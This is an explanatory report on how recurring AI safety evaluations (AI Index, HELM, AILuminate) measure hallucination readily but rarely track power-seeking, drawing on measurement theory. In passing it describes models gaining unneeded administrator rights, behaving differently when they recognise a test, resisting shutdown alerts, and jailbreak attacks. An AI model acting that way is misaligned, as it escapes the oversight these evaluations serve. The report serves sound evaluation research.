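# Why recurring AI safety evaluations come to measure what is easy to measure

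## What is being measured, and what it means for a programme to narrow

An AI safety evaluation tests an AI system to learn whether it could cause harm, and whether it would. Many evaluations are run once, for a research paper. Others recur. A benchmark comes out in numbered versions, an institute issues a report every year, and a company publishes a system card with each new model, reporting the tests it ran on that model. A *recurring programme* is any such effort that publishes results repeatedly so that readers can compare them, and each published round is an *edition*. The charge against these programmes is that over successive editions they settle on properties that are easy to score, such as how often a model states falsehoods, and leave out those that are hard to score, such as whether a model tries to gain power.

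Checking that charge requires some vocabulary, most of which comes from psychology and official statistics. Both fields have long published measurements of things they cannot observe directly.

### A cup of tea that is 62.5% hot

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, imagine a tester measuring the heat of a cup of tea without any theory of how heat makes liquids expand, and so without a proper thermometer. The tester gathers whatever reacts to heat: several glass tubes of unknown liquid with a single mark on each, a piece of chocolate, and two people's hands. The tester puts each into the tea in turn and records whether the liquid passes the mark, the chocolate melts or the person flinches. Five of the eight results are positive, so the tester reports the tea's temperature as 62.5%.

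Temperature is the *construct* here. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) defines a construct as a theoretical attribute that a test sets out to measure but nobody can observe directly. Honesty, literacy and unemployment are other examples. The flinching hand is a *proxy*, something easier to observe that stands in for the construct. The eight dips and the rule for adding them up make a *benchmark*, which *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) describes as a dataset combined with a metric that reduces performance to one score. If a café ran the same eight dips every January and printed the result on its menu, the figure would become an *indicator*, a number published regularly to represent a property people care about. *Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators* gives a similar definition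 and adds that people often use the word loosely for any data on social conditions.

The 62.5% score is somewhat informative, since hotter tea does produce more positive results. But nobody can say what 70% would mean, or what happens beyond the range of the tea already tested, and the score depends on what happened to be in the kitchen. Replacing a hand with a second piece of chocolate may lower the score even if the tea's temperature stays the same. The score lacks *construct validity*, which is how well a score supports claims about the construct it is named after. AI benchmarks have much the same problem. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) contrasts them with rulers and scales because they measure abstract constructs indirectly, and no definite metric for those constructs exists.

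Validity is a matter of degree, and there are several kinds of evidence for it. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, includes content validity (whether the tasks represent all the important aspects of the phenomenon) and convergent and discriminant validity (whether scores agree with tests of similar things and only with those). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) illustrates the last two with MATH and FrontierMath, which are both mathematics benchmarks. If models' scores on MATH correlate no better with their scores on FrontierMath than with their scores on history trivia, it becomes hard to justify calling either benchmark a test of mathematics, because both may be measuring a general ability to do well on benchmarks. Another kind is predictive validity, which is whether a score forecasts what a system does once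 people are using it.

Benchmark designers have mostly not collected this evidence. Voudouris and colleagues report that nearly half of the 445 benchmarks in that review aimed to measure phenomena with contested or missing definitions, and fewer than one in six used any statistical testing to support comparisons. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on a 2026 draft, the American standards agency NIST says consistent practice in this area is "only beginning to emerge".

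A reliable test gives the same result when repeated, but *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that a benchmark can reproduce the same score while systematically under-covering its construct. A smooth trend in scores across ten editions of a recurring evaluation therefore suggests that the test is reliable, but not that it covers the whole construct named in its title.

### What a system can do and what it tends to do

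An unbroken wine glass is fragile because it would break if somebody struck it hard enough. Philosophers call properties of this kind dispositions. To measure fragility, one keeps the glass the same, varies the force of the blow, and records how the chance of breaking changes. Voudouris and colleagues argue that the properties people want to know about in AI systems are also dispositions, and they sort these properties by what the tester has to vary.

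A *capability* is what a system can do, and it shows in how success changes with the difficulty of the task, such as the number of digits in a sum or steps in an argument. A *propensity* is what a system tends to do, and it shows in how behaviour changes with incentives and circumstances, such as whether the prompt presents a harmful act as justified, whether the user seems malicious, or whether there are signs that somebody is watching. Formally, both are conditional probabilities of a behaviour given its context. A system can have either one without the other. For example, one model may be quite capable of writing malicious software but almost never do it, while another may be willing to write it but do it badly.

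Two cases recur throughout this report. The first is the *hallucination rate*, the share of a model's answers or summaries that contain false or unsupported statements under a stated scoring rule. A tester can give the model a thousand documents, ask for a summary of each, and count the summaries that make claims the document does not support. The tester needs only the document and the summary to judge each one, and a second program can do much of the counting.

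*Power-seeking* is a propensity to gain or keep resources, access or influence beyond what the task calls for. For example, a model asked to tidy a company's files might give itself administrator rights along the way. To measure this, a tester has to build a situation in which the model can gain extra power, vary how tempting that power is, and follow a long chain of actions. The tester must then decide whether the task called for those rights, and two careful graders may well disagree. A further difficulty is *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. A model that holds back because it recognises the test will get the same score as one that would not have taken the rights anyway.

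Hallucination and power-seeking are both propensities, so a recurring programme that reports hallucination is not measuring capabilities only. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, gives a model's tendency to hallucinate as its example of a propensity in its summary of the European Union's Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose AI. The difference is that testers can score hallucination more easily. Anyone who says a power-seeking figure is missing because propensities can't be measured has to explain why the same programme reports a figure for hallucination.

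The hallucination rate also deserves some suspicion, because being easy to score does not make it a good measure. An average over whichever thousand documents the tester had to hand is rather like the 62.5% tea. It does not show how the rate changes when a user presses for an answer the model does not have.

### How a programme narrows

*Coverage* is the share of properties with a published measurement, out of all those a programme's publishers say matter. If they name ten properties and publish figures for six, coverage is 60%. Adding five more tests for hallucination, which they already measure, leaves it at 60%. *Narrowing* is a fall in coverage from one edition to the next because an indicator has disappeared or decayed. Both editions must be compared against the same list of properties, because otherwise publishers could raise coverage by removing those that are hard to measure. Adding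 a newly recognised danger without a test also lowers coverage, but it would be unfair to call this narrowing because no indicator has been lost.

Suppose the first edition of a yearly report tests models on 400 simulated office jobs. Each job offers the model some access it doesn't need, and human graders read every transcript. Later editions could lose the report's power-seeking indicator in four ways.

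The most obvious way for the programme to narrow is for the editors to drop the power-seeking figure. Anyone who compares the second edition with the first can then see that it is missing.

Evaluators may instead replace the test with a proxy. They now use a questionnaire to ask the model whether it would accept being switched off, and the chapter keeps its title, although what a model writes about its conduct may be a poor guide to how it behaves. Yu and colleagues describe a related fault in safety benchmarks, where testers conflate measures such as refusal rates with real-world outcomes, and point out that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm.

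The editors might instead redefine the measure. The simulations continue, but a case now counts only if the model broke an explicit written rule, so quietly accumulating permissions that no rule mentioned no longer counts. The published rate drops although no model behaves differently. Statisticians call such a change of method a *series break*, meaning that the new figures can't be compared with the old ones, and a careful publisher marks the break in the table.

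The last way a programme can narrow is by collecting less data while keeping the same name, definition and method. When money is short, it might cut 400 simulations to 20. If the model takes the needless access in 5% of runs, testers will see about 20 cases in 400 runs, but only one on average in 20 runs. With 20 runs, there is a 36% chance (0.95 to the power of 20) that they will see none, and the report will then give a rate of 0%, which looks like good news.

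Counting chapter headings would reveal only indicators that had been dropped. Detecting other kinds of narrowing requires treating a property as covered only while its number still supports claims about it. That is a judgement about construct validity, which leaves considerable room for disagreement. Some replacements are improvements. If every model now gets full marks on an old benchmark and the publishers replace it with a harder test of the same construct, coverage has not fallen.

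A single edition also cannot show narrowing, however little it covers. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports an analysis that mapped 194,955 benchmark questions onto the EU AI Act's taxonomy of model capabilities. Hallucination accounted for 61.6% of the coverage relevant to regulation and the reliability of performance for 31.2%, while evading human oversight, self-replication and autonomous AI development had no coverage. This fits the finding of Yu and colleagues that 81% of the 210 safety benchmarks they surveyed test only predefined, known risks. But both results are snapshots, and they would look the same whether the field had lost its tests of power-seeking or never built any. The question count also includes only public benchmarks, so it would miss simulations that companies run in-house.

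The possible causes of a programme's narrowness depend on whether it became narrow or started that way. The cost of maintaining a test may explain why it was dropped, but it cannot explain why nobody wrote one. Difficulty easily explains why a test never existed. It less easily explains why one ran for three editions and then disappeared, unless something about the models changed in the meantime.

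### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Discussions of measures that go wrong often soon turn to two adages from the 1970s. One is Goodhart's law, which came from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to target the quantity of money in the economy, as a manageable intermediate step towards controlling inflation. Each country picked the measure of money that had so far had the steadiest relationship with incomes. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. The British economist Charles Goodhart remarked on this in *Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience*, a paper for a conference in Sydney that July. The Reserve Bank of Australia lists the paper as the first reference to the law. Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse"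 once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law* (2018) he recalls this as a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The version most people know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a 1997 restatement by Marilyn Strathern.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell formulated his law while writing about the evaluation of social programmes. It says that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it is to distort the social process it was meant to monitor. One of his examples is the police clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. Under pressure to raise it, some officers failed to record complaints they could not solve, which made the statistic less accurate. The pressure also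 distorted the justice process, because some burglars got lighter sentences in return for confessing to a string of earlier burglaries, possibly including ones they had not committed.

Both men were describing an indicator in use. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) does the same, distinguishing several failures that begin when people push a metric so hard that improving it further does no good or does damage. Yu and colleagues apply the two laws to AI safety in this sense, warning that fixed metrics are prone to gaming. Narrowing, by contrast, concerns which indicators remain in the next edition. A programme could keep all its original indicators while developers game every one of them, or it could drop one that nobody had gamed because the grant ran out.

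Reducing one of these dangers may increase the other. Campbell noticed that people in Chicago distrusted the voting figures but trusted the census. He thought they were right, because votes decided jobs and money, while hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions. But nobody will defend an unused indicator when the budget shrinks, whereas people would notice if a heavily used one were dropped, whether or not it was corrupted.

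So the two laws don't explain the survival of indicators, and there are four other possible explanations. The first is that nobody can yet measure a propensity such as power-seeking well enough to justify publishing a regular figure. The second is that the people who fund, run and cite evaluations gain more from easy measures, which give quick and comparable scores. The third is that costly indicators are hard to sustain because they need fresh scenarios, skilled graders and steady funding for every edition. The fourth is that researchers still study propensities but publish the results outside the recurring series that critics have been examining.

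## What public AI safety series measured from one edition to the next

All four explanations assume that recurring programmes lack something they ought to have. Three public programmes have published enough to compare, so readers can check whether they lost it or never had it. The first is the responsible-AI chapter of the AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The second is HELM, a family of benchmarks from a separate Stanford group. The third is AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and researchers.

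### Three editions of the AI Index

The AI Index's editors run few model tests themselves and mostly collect what others have published. An indicator can therefore disappear from the chapter because the editors preferred a newer one, or because the people who ran the test stopped. The table compares Reuel's *Responsible AI* (2024), Reuel's *Responsible AI* (2025) and Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026).

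| Edition | Dimensions of responsible AI | Safety benchmarks that developers reported | Main benchmark scores in the chapter | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6, in four groups | 9 of 25 cells filled (5 benchmarks, 5 models) | DecodingTrust | MACHIAVELLI, as featured research |
| 2025 | 6, in four groups | 17 of 63 cells filled (9 benchmarks, 7 models) | HHEM, FACTS, SimpleQA, HELM Safety, AIR-Bench | No benchmark |
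| 2026 | 14, in three layers | 5 of 63 cells filled (9 benchmarks, 7 models) | HHEM, AA-Omniscience, HELM Safety, AILuminate | No benchmark |

The last column looks like a clear case of narrowing. In 2024 Reuel gave two pages to MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that uses 134 choose-your-own-adventure games to measure how far a model pursues power, deceives other characters and does harm. One chart compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with an agent that chose its moves at random. Reuel called the benchmark one of the first significant attempts to assess traits such as power-seeking. Neither later chapter includes a similar benchmark.

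But MACHIAVELLI appeared under the heading "Featured Research", which Reuel used for notable papers of the previous year. Two other safety papers shared the heading, one on a dataset of harmful requests and the other on attacking models with strings of gibberish, and neither was featured again in 2025. We can therefore infer little from MACHIAVELLI's absence, since the AI Index had never promised a yearly figure for power-seeking. The reason may be one that the 2024 chapter lists among its highlights, that extreme AI risks are difficult to analyse because existential threats are theoretical while short-term harms are already tangible.

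Later editions also treated other awkward propensities as one-off features. The 2025 chapter describes ToolEmu, a simulated environment for testing AI agents, in which even the safest agents failed in 23.9% of critical scenarios, for instance by misdirecting payments. The 2026 chapter describes INTIMA, which uses 368 prompts to test whether chatbots encourage emotional dependence or maintain emotional distance. Either will become a series only if someone runs it again and the editors print the result.

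In 2026, Stanford HAI more than doubled the list of dimensions, adding autonomy and human agency, environmental sustainability, and human oversight and contestability, among others. The definitions of autonomy and oversight do not cover power-seeking, although the names might suggest it. Autonomy refers to the autonomy of the people using the system, and the example is a well-being chatbot that makes clear it is not a human. Oversight means that a person can challenge a decision, as when a job applicant asks for a human to review a rejection.

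The wording closest to power-seeking became weaker. In 2024 the definition of security and safety included "the potential dangers of advanced AI systems". In the 2025 table Reuel replaced that phrase with the monitoring and management of safety-critical systems, although a similar phrase remained in the introduction to the safety section. The 2026 definition of safety is about analysing what happens outside a system's normal operating conditions. No indicator was lost with the 2024 phrase, because no figure had ever been attached to it. But when the definitions no longer mention a danger, the lack of an indicator for it will not show up as a gap in coverage.

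Measurement did not expand along with the list. Stanford HAI concedes that there is no standardised data for tracking fairness, privacy or explainability from year to year. All three were also on the list in 2024.

### Counting the ticks

Developers' own reporting fell more steeply. Each year the editors pick some leading models and record which well-known safety benchmarks the developer published results for. In 2025 they checked seven models against nine benchmarks, which covered social bias, responses to harmful requests, toxic conversation, hacking skill, hazardous knowledge, factual accuracy and manipulation. Developers had published results for 17 of the 63 model-benchmark pairs, or 27%. In 2026 the editors checked seven newer models against the same nine benchmarks and found results for five pairs, or 8%.

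Part of that fall comes from the choice of models. The 2025 table included two from OpenAI, o1 and GPT-4.5, with six ticks each, so one company supplied 12 of the 17. The 2026 table has only one OpenAI model, and the French company Mistral fills the spare column. A fairer comparison takes the six developers who appear in both years and counts OpenAI once:

- In 2025 they had 11 ticks in 54 cells: six for OpenAI, three for Anthropic, one each for Google and DeepSeek, and none for Meta or xAI.
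- In 2026 they had four ticks in 54 cells: three for Anthropic and one for OpenAI.

The drop survives the correction, though OpenAI accounts for five of the seven lost ticks. Anthropic's number did not change.

The drop is harder to interpret, because a developer who had moved on to a newer safety test would get the same blank cell as one who had stopped testing. The editors kept the same nine safety benchmarks, most of which date from 2024 and one from 2021. In the companion table on capabilities, they removed one mathematics test, updated another and added four newer benchmarks. That table also became emptier, going from 34 of 42 cells filled to 36 of 63, which is hardly evidence that companies had lost interest in showing what their models can do. Stanford HAI adds that developers also run internal evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) but rarely disclose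 the results on a common set of benchmarks. Some of those results are in system cards.

The tables show a decline in comparable public reporting, which makes it harder to compare companies, but they do not show easy measures replacing hard ones. None of the nine benchmarks measures power-seeking in either year. The only benchmark ticked for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 is StrongREJECT, a test of resistance to harmful requests, so OpenAI did not report a result even on SimpleQA, an easily scored factual quiz written by its own researchers.

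This comparison can't include 2024 because the benchmarks changed between 2024 and 2025, creating a break in the series. The 2024 table had ticks in nine of its 25 cells (36%), but only one of its five benchmarks, the social bias test BBQ, was among the later nine.

### Hallucination, the best-covered property

Factuality is the one area where Stanford HAI describes evaluation as "maturing", and the 2026 chapter covers it with two leaderboards. The Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) leaderboard, from the company Vectara, measures how often models add unsupported claims when they summarise news articles. The rate ranges from 1.8% to 5.4% among its top 15 models. AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, tests models with 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and mathematics, and does not penalise them for declining to answer. Its hallucination rates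 range from 22% to 94% across 26 models.

Hallucination looks like a small problem on the first leaderboard and a huge one on the second. Although the figures share a name, Stanford HAI warns that the two scales are not directly comparable.

HHEM is the only hallucination measure whose scores appear in both the 2025 and the 2026 chapters. The top 15 models ranged from 1.3% to 2.9% in 2025, and the upper end seems to have roughly doubled in 2026, but this rise is not evidence that models hallucinate more. Stanford HAI notes that the newer results "reflect a different set of models", and the two lists of 15 have no model name in common. Only one model on the 2026 list scored 2.9% or lower, so the 2025 models would have filled almost all the top places if they had stayed on the leaderboard with their old scores. Either they had been removed or the test had become harder.

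The other factuality tests changed from one edition to the next. TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, was the most cited of the five safety benchmarks that Reuel tracked in 2024. In 2023, 369 papers mentioned it, and three of the five developers reported a score on it. A year later Reuel listed it among the benchmarks that had failed to gain widespread adoption. The 2025 chapter promoted FACTS and SimpleQA as replacements. The best model scored 83.6% on FACTS, which checks long answers against a source document, and answered 42.7% of the questions correctly on SimpleQA. Reuel welcomed the new tests partly because HHEM seemed close to saturation, the point at which models score so well that a test no longer separates them. The factuality pages of the 2026 chapter cover HHEM and AA-Omniscience instead.

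A property can therefore stay in a programme while its indicators keep changing. Hallucination, unlike power-seeking, has had a published number in both of the last two editions, but nobody could tell from those numbers whether the problem is getting better.

The same turnover affected broader safety scores. DecodingTrust, which combined bias, privacy, machine ethics and other traits into one trustworthiness score, had a page in the 2024 edition but was no longer among the main benchmarks in 2025. AIR-Bench appeared that year, with 314 narrow risks drawn from government regulations and company policies. It measured how often models refused risky requests, with rates from 25% to 91%. By 2026, AILuminate, which has 12 hazard categories, had replaced it alongside HELM Safety. The figures that appear in all three editions include the number of reported AI incidents (123, then 233, then 362) and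 the average score on an index of how much developers disclose (37, then 58, then 40, out of 100), neither of which measures how a model behaves.

### HELM, from seven metrics to maintenance mode

The Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) at Stanford released HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) in November 2022 to avoid judging models by accuracy alone. It had seven metrics: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. A year later, in *HELM Lite*, Liang, Mai and colleagues described it as comprehensive but "quite heavyweight" and introduced a lighter version.

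They listed what they had cut and why, which few programmes do, and the reasons are quite different from one another:

- **Calibration** went because many newer models no longer gave outsiders the probabilities a tester needs to compute it.
- **Perplexity**, a measure of how well a model predicts a body of text, went for the same reason, and because computing it for long documents involved many awkward special cases.
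- **Robustness and fairness** depended on running altered versions of each question. Liang and colleagues stopped doing this because the resulting scores had turned out to correlate well with accuracy.
- **Information retrieval**, one of the tasks, went because it was very expensive to run.
- **Repeat runs** fell from three random choices of worked examples to one. They accepted that individual results would vary more and hoped that the totals would stay stable.

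That list has no separate entry for bias or toxicity. HELM Lite covers only capabilities, and Liang and colleagues left safety to a future benchmark they were developing with MLCommons. They used the freed space to add questions on medicine, law and translation. These questions broadened the benchmark's subject matter, but they also test accuracy, so they don't improve coverage of the other properties.

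The series plainly narrowed when it dropped calibration, which it did because developers had closed off access to the probabilities. Calibration was still as easy to define and as worth knowing as before. Whether dropping robustness and fairness also narrowed the series is more debatable. If two scores rise and fall together across every model, the second adds little information, and dropping it may be sensible. But Liang and colleagues limited the point to "the simple ones we defined", and a correlation found among the models of 2022 might not hold among later ones. Nobody can check whether it does once the altered questions are gone.

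*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), released in November, combined five existing benchmarks and ran them on 24 models. One of them, BBQ, has 58,492 multiple-choice questions on social bias, so the series again measured one of the properties it had lost. The other four consist of requests or conversations that a model should handle carefully, ranging from a set of 100 blunt requests, such as how to make a bomb, to a set of 38,961 attempts by testers to draw out harmful replies. Two other language models graded the answers to these four, and the headline score is the average over all five benchmarks.

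The choice of risks limited what this suite could find. Kaiyom and colleagues took their six categories (violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception) from a taxonomy based on developers' acceptable use policies. These policies list what customers may not do with a model, so there is no reason for them to cover actions the model itself might take, such as acquiring administrator rights. Even the deception category is narrower than its name suggests. In the example from HarmBench, one of the five benchmarks, someone asks for an email that will persuade a named woman to click on a link. This tests whether the model helps a person deceive someone else, not whether it would deceive the person it is working for.

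Kaiyom and colleagues acknowledge that their suite does not cover every risk, that it lacks depth on those it does cover, and that the best models may still behave unsafely. They also noticed early that high scores were a sign of saturation. When they added automatically generated attacks to the HarmBench requests, the scores of nine models fell by 25.9% on average, so the models had scored high partly because the original requests included no such attacks.

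Later editions support the worry about saturation. In the 2025 AI Index, the leading model scored 0.977 out of 1. In 2026, with the same five benchmarks in the suite, Stanford HAI found that most models from 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98, and suggested that the tests may no longer be sensitive enough to detect meaningful differences. Stanford AIMS's database entry *SimpleSafetyTests* marks one of the five, a set of 100 blunt requests, as saturated after results from 81 models. The scores had become less useful for choosing between two recent models.

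Meanwhile HELM grew in other directions. Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* lists versions for images, audio and medical tasks, and Stanford CRFM launched one for Arabic as late as 18 December 2025. The project went into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026. Under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers will fix significant bugs when they have time, and the existing leaderboards will stay online but receive no new evaluations. Tests may also stop working as companies retire old models or change the interfaces used to access them.

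The policy gives no reason for the decision, though the maintainers write that they can no longer support research collaborations "due to the lack of bandwidth". That suggests too few people, but it leaves open whether money ran out, staff moved on, or the group preferred other work. The decision also ended HELM Safety, which was fully automated and about as easy to score as a safety test can be, so the difficult measures were not singled out. HELM Safety was one of the AI Index's two standard sources of safety scores, and it will provide none for models released after that date.

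### AILuminate and what was added to it

MLCommons, which already ran well-known benchmarks of computing speed, released AILuminate v1.0 on 4 December 2024, less than a month after HELM Safety appeared. insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) reports that the new benchmark was meant to give companies grades they could use immediately in their decisions. MLCommons president Peter Mattson compared AI with cars and complained that businesses had no standard way to judge a product's safety.

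A tester prompts the system in ways that could draw out dangerous, illegal or undesirable replies in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime and child exploitation. The system gets one of five grades, from "Poor" to "Excellent". In the results Stanford HAI printed in 2026, leading systems mostly received "Good" or "Very Good".

MLCommons then added a second test, so far only in trial version 0.5, in which the tester disguises or manipulates requests to get round a model's safeguards. Nearly every system did worse, and some fell by a full grade or more. The first test covered only open requests, so the second clearly widened the programme by adding attempts to trick the model, which are closer to the situation in which harm would occur. The second test also comes closer to measuring a propensity, because the hazard stays the same while the circumstances of the request vary.

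For now the addition is of limited use as an indicator, because the trial results identify models by number rather than name. Readers cannot look up a particular product or check whether its successor has improved.

Like HELM Safety, AILuminate tests whether a model will provide something harmful to a person who wants it. A model seeking power would be more likely to show it during a long, innocent task, by taking access that nobody had mentioned. It would have little opportunity to do so when replying to a hazardous prompt. Extending AILuminate to more hazards, more languages or better-disguised requests would improve its measurement of harmful replies but leave power-seeking untested.

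### Why 210 benchmarks cannot show a trend

These three programmes are a small part of the field. In the broadest survey available, Yu and colleagues sorted 210 safety benchmarks by whether people are aware of the risk and whether they understand it.

| Class of risk | What a benchmark in it does | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Known and understood | Tests a predefined risk with predetermined triggers, such as fixed jailbreak prompts | 170 |
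| Anticipated but poorly understood | Searches for new versions of a risk, for example by generating attacks automatically | 33 |
| Documented elsewhere but neglected in safety testing | Tests a familiar machine-learning failure, such as poor performance on unfamiliar data | 5 |
| Unforeseen | Looks for behaviour that nobody had predicted | 2 |

Yu and colleagues credit work like the two entries in the last row with revealing that unexpected behaviour, such as emergent goal-seeking, can be found at all. They also found that only 72 of the 210 (34%) state which risks they leave out, so users of the other 138 have to work out the gaps themselves.

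The classes describe how a test looks for a risk, so 170 is not the number of benchmarks that measure easy things. A test of a hard-to-measure propensity can belong in the first class. MACHIAVELLI, for example, tests for power-seeking with a fixed set of games and a predefined idea of what counts as seeking power. A field could therefore have many power-seeking tests or none and still be 81% "known and understood".

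The survey also doesn't show whether testers came to rely more or less on predefined risks over time. Suppose 105 of the benchmarks came out in an earlier period and 105 in a later one. The total using predefined risks would be 170 whether the number fell from 95 to 75 or rose from 75 to 95.

Dating each benchmark would solve that problem, but the survey still could not detect narrowing that occurs when people stop using some benchmarks. It includes everything ever published, so a benchmark that nobody has run for three years counts as much as one in every system card. Kaiyom and colleagues cite an earlier review that found 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers had used only 12 to evaluate leading models by March 2024. To show narrowing, a survey would have to track which benchmarks are in use each year and classify them the same way each time. Researchers could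 repeat this survey on that basis in 2028.

### Which series narrowed

HELM is the only programme here that strictly narrowed what it measured. It stopped publishing calibration, robustness and fairness results, later restored a measure of bias, and no longer adds any results. Developers' reporting on the nine benchmarks in the AI Index also shrank between 2025 and 2026. This left fewer published results to compare, but developers may have continued some of the testing under other names.

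Coverage of power-seeking was narrow from the start in the AI Index's regular safety scores, HELM Safety, and AILuminate, and none of them dropped a figure for it between editions. In other respects, the AI Index and AILuminate broadened. The AI Index named more dimensions and added a second kind of hallucination test, and AILuminate added tests of models under attack.

The charge is therefore half right. Public series publish hallucination rates but not power-seeking rates, though they did not gradually replace one with the other. The main question is why nobody began a public series on power-seeking, even after a benchmark for it appeared in the AI Index in 2024.

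## The view that propensities cannot yet be measured well enough

One possible reason nobody began a public series on power-seeking is that nobody has a suitable test. A yearly report needs a test whose results remain comparable when other people run it on other models the next year. If no test can do that, leaving the figure out is the responsible choice. A rate of 0% from a badly built test would falsely reassure people, and a rate of 40% from a contrived one would alarm them needlessly.

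Stanford HAI lends this view some support by noting that public evaluation platforms concentrate on reasoning, coding and mathematics, partly because properties such as fairness depend heavily on context. A fairness metric that suits a hiring tool may not suit a medical one, and power-seeking depends on context at least as much as fairness does.

### A curve, not an average

Voudouris and colleagues write a propensity as a function p(v | π, θ), the probability of a behaviour v given π and θ. The behaviour might be taking administrator rights that a task does not require. π stands for the features of the situation that might tempt or deter the model, such as how useful the rights would be and whether anybody seems to be watching. θ stands for the properties of the system that make it respond as it does. To measure the propensity, a tester keeps the system fixed, changes π step by step, and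 records how often v occurs at each step. The result is a curve, or a surface if several features vary at once.

Averaging over fixed prompts loses that curve. Suppose half the prompts in a test offer a weak temptation and half a strong one. Model A takes the rights in none of the weak cases and 10% of the strong ones, while model B takes them in 5% of both. Both models score 5%. But if 95% of customers' jobs involve only weak temptation, A will take the rights in 0.5% of jobs and B in 5%. The score is a weighted sum, Σ w(π) p(v | π, θ), where w(π) is the share of prompts at each level of temptation. The tester chose those shares, and a different mix could give the same model a different score.

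Red-teamers search for prompts that make a model misbehave. Finding one shows that the model can misbehave, but not whether it would do so in ordinary situations or only in response to a contrived prompt.

Drawing the curve properly requires a theory of which features belong in π. The tester must also measure those features independently of the model's reaction, since otherwise "strong temptation" would just mean "whatever made the model misbehave". Voudouris and colleagues concede that no mature theory of this kind exists for AI. Some parts of the curve are also too dangerous to test, so the tester has to extrapolate from harmless situations that resemble them. They see solving these problems as the field's main scientific task, and point out that early thermometry made progress with a mistaken theory of heat. Someone who thinks publication should wait can accept all of this and still argue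 that regular propensity results should not be published until the measurements work.

### How testers score hallucination

A summary-based rate is the share of summaries that contain an unsupported claim, so 20 out of 1,000 is a rate of 2%. The source article is enough to settle a dispute about any one summary.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, test what models know without a source in front of them. They ask for short, exact answers, allow no search tools, and tell the model to answer only if it is confident. A second model compares each reply with the reference answer and marks it correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The formula is:

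hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (partially correct + incorrect + not attempted)

The hallucination rate leaves correct answers out of its denominator. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right and guesses wrongly on the other ten therefore has a rate of 100%, while a model that knows nothing and admits it every time has a rate of 0%. Jackson and colleagues also publish an index that takes account of knowledge, 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions. They acknowledge that even on this index, a model that declined every question would score 0 and rank fourth among the 36 they tested.

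The two published scales, one in low single figures and the other reaching above 90%, differ partly because they use different denominators. GPT-5 answered 39% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%. That rate covers only the 61% of questions it did not get fully right, so it gave wrong answers to about 49% of all the questions, still roughly ten times the typical summary-based rate. The rest of the gap comes from the task. A model summarising an article has the facts in front of it, whereas AA-Omniscience does not supply them, and Jackson and colleagues filtered the questions to keep them hard for leading models.

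Neither test measures a curve across values of π. AA-Omniscience tells every model that it is better to abstain than to be wrong, so it measures hallucination at a single value of π. A user who insists on an answer creates a different value. But the tests give consistent results when repeated. Jackson and colleagues found so little variation across ten runs on a sample of models that they score each model from a single run.

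### Four choices behind a power-seeking rate

A tester who wants a comparable number for power-seeking has to decide what counts, which incentives to offer, where to set the test, and who judges the result.

Definitions of power-seeking differ widely. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) counts attempts to acquire resources, evade oversight or resist termination beyond what the task requires, and includes self-preservation. *Human Values Matter* (2026), a study of AI agents in a simulated economy, classifies self-preservation separately and reserves "power-seeking" for control or surplus beyond what an agent needs to survive in the short term. An agent that attacks another only to avoid starving would not count. *Cortex* (2026) scores written answers rather than actions, using a model judge to rate from 1 to 4 how strongly an answer expresses a desire for power.

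A decision like this can greatly change a result. During some SysAdmin tasks, Azarm and colleagues sent the model a security alert, with the correct code, telling it to abandon its work. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts, usually on the grounds that they were social engineering, which a careful human administrator might also suspect. Azarm and colleagues recorded the refusals separately, as "resistance to goal modification", so they did not affect the model's power-seeking rate of about 1%. Counting them as resistance to termination would have made the result much more alarming.

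The tester also decides what the extra power is useful for and how much pressure to apply. A deadline, a threat of replacement, an offer of more authority and a broken official procedure are possible values of π, and there is no theory for determining which matter most.

It is hard to make a test's setting both realistic and repeatable. Real online services change or shut down, so a test that used them would differ from year to year. *SchemeArena* (2026), a test of whether AI agents scheme, avoids this by having a language model, GPT-4o, invent the output of every tool. The test can then run for as long as GPT-4o remains available, but the model under test may detect that the outputs are invented.

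Judging a propensity is harder than judging hallucination because there is no reference answer. The judge has to work out what the job required, just as the model had to. The model judge in SysAdmin flagged 51 tasks as power-seeking, and human reviewers rejected 11 of those flags. Numerical scales also cause problems. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) counts an answer as misaligned only if its coherence and alignment scores pass two cut-offs, and warns that the reported rate depends on where the tester sets them.

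### How many runs a rare behaviour needs

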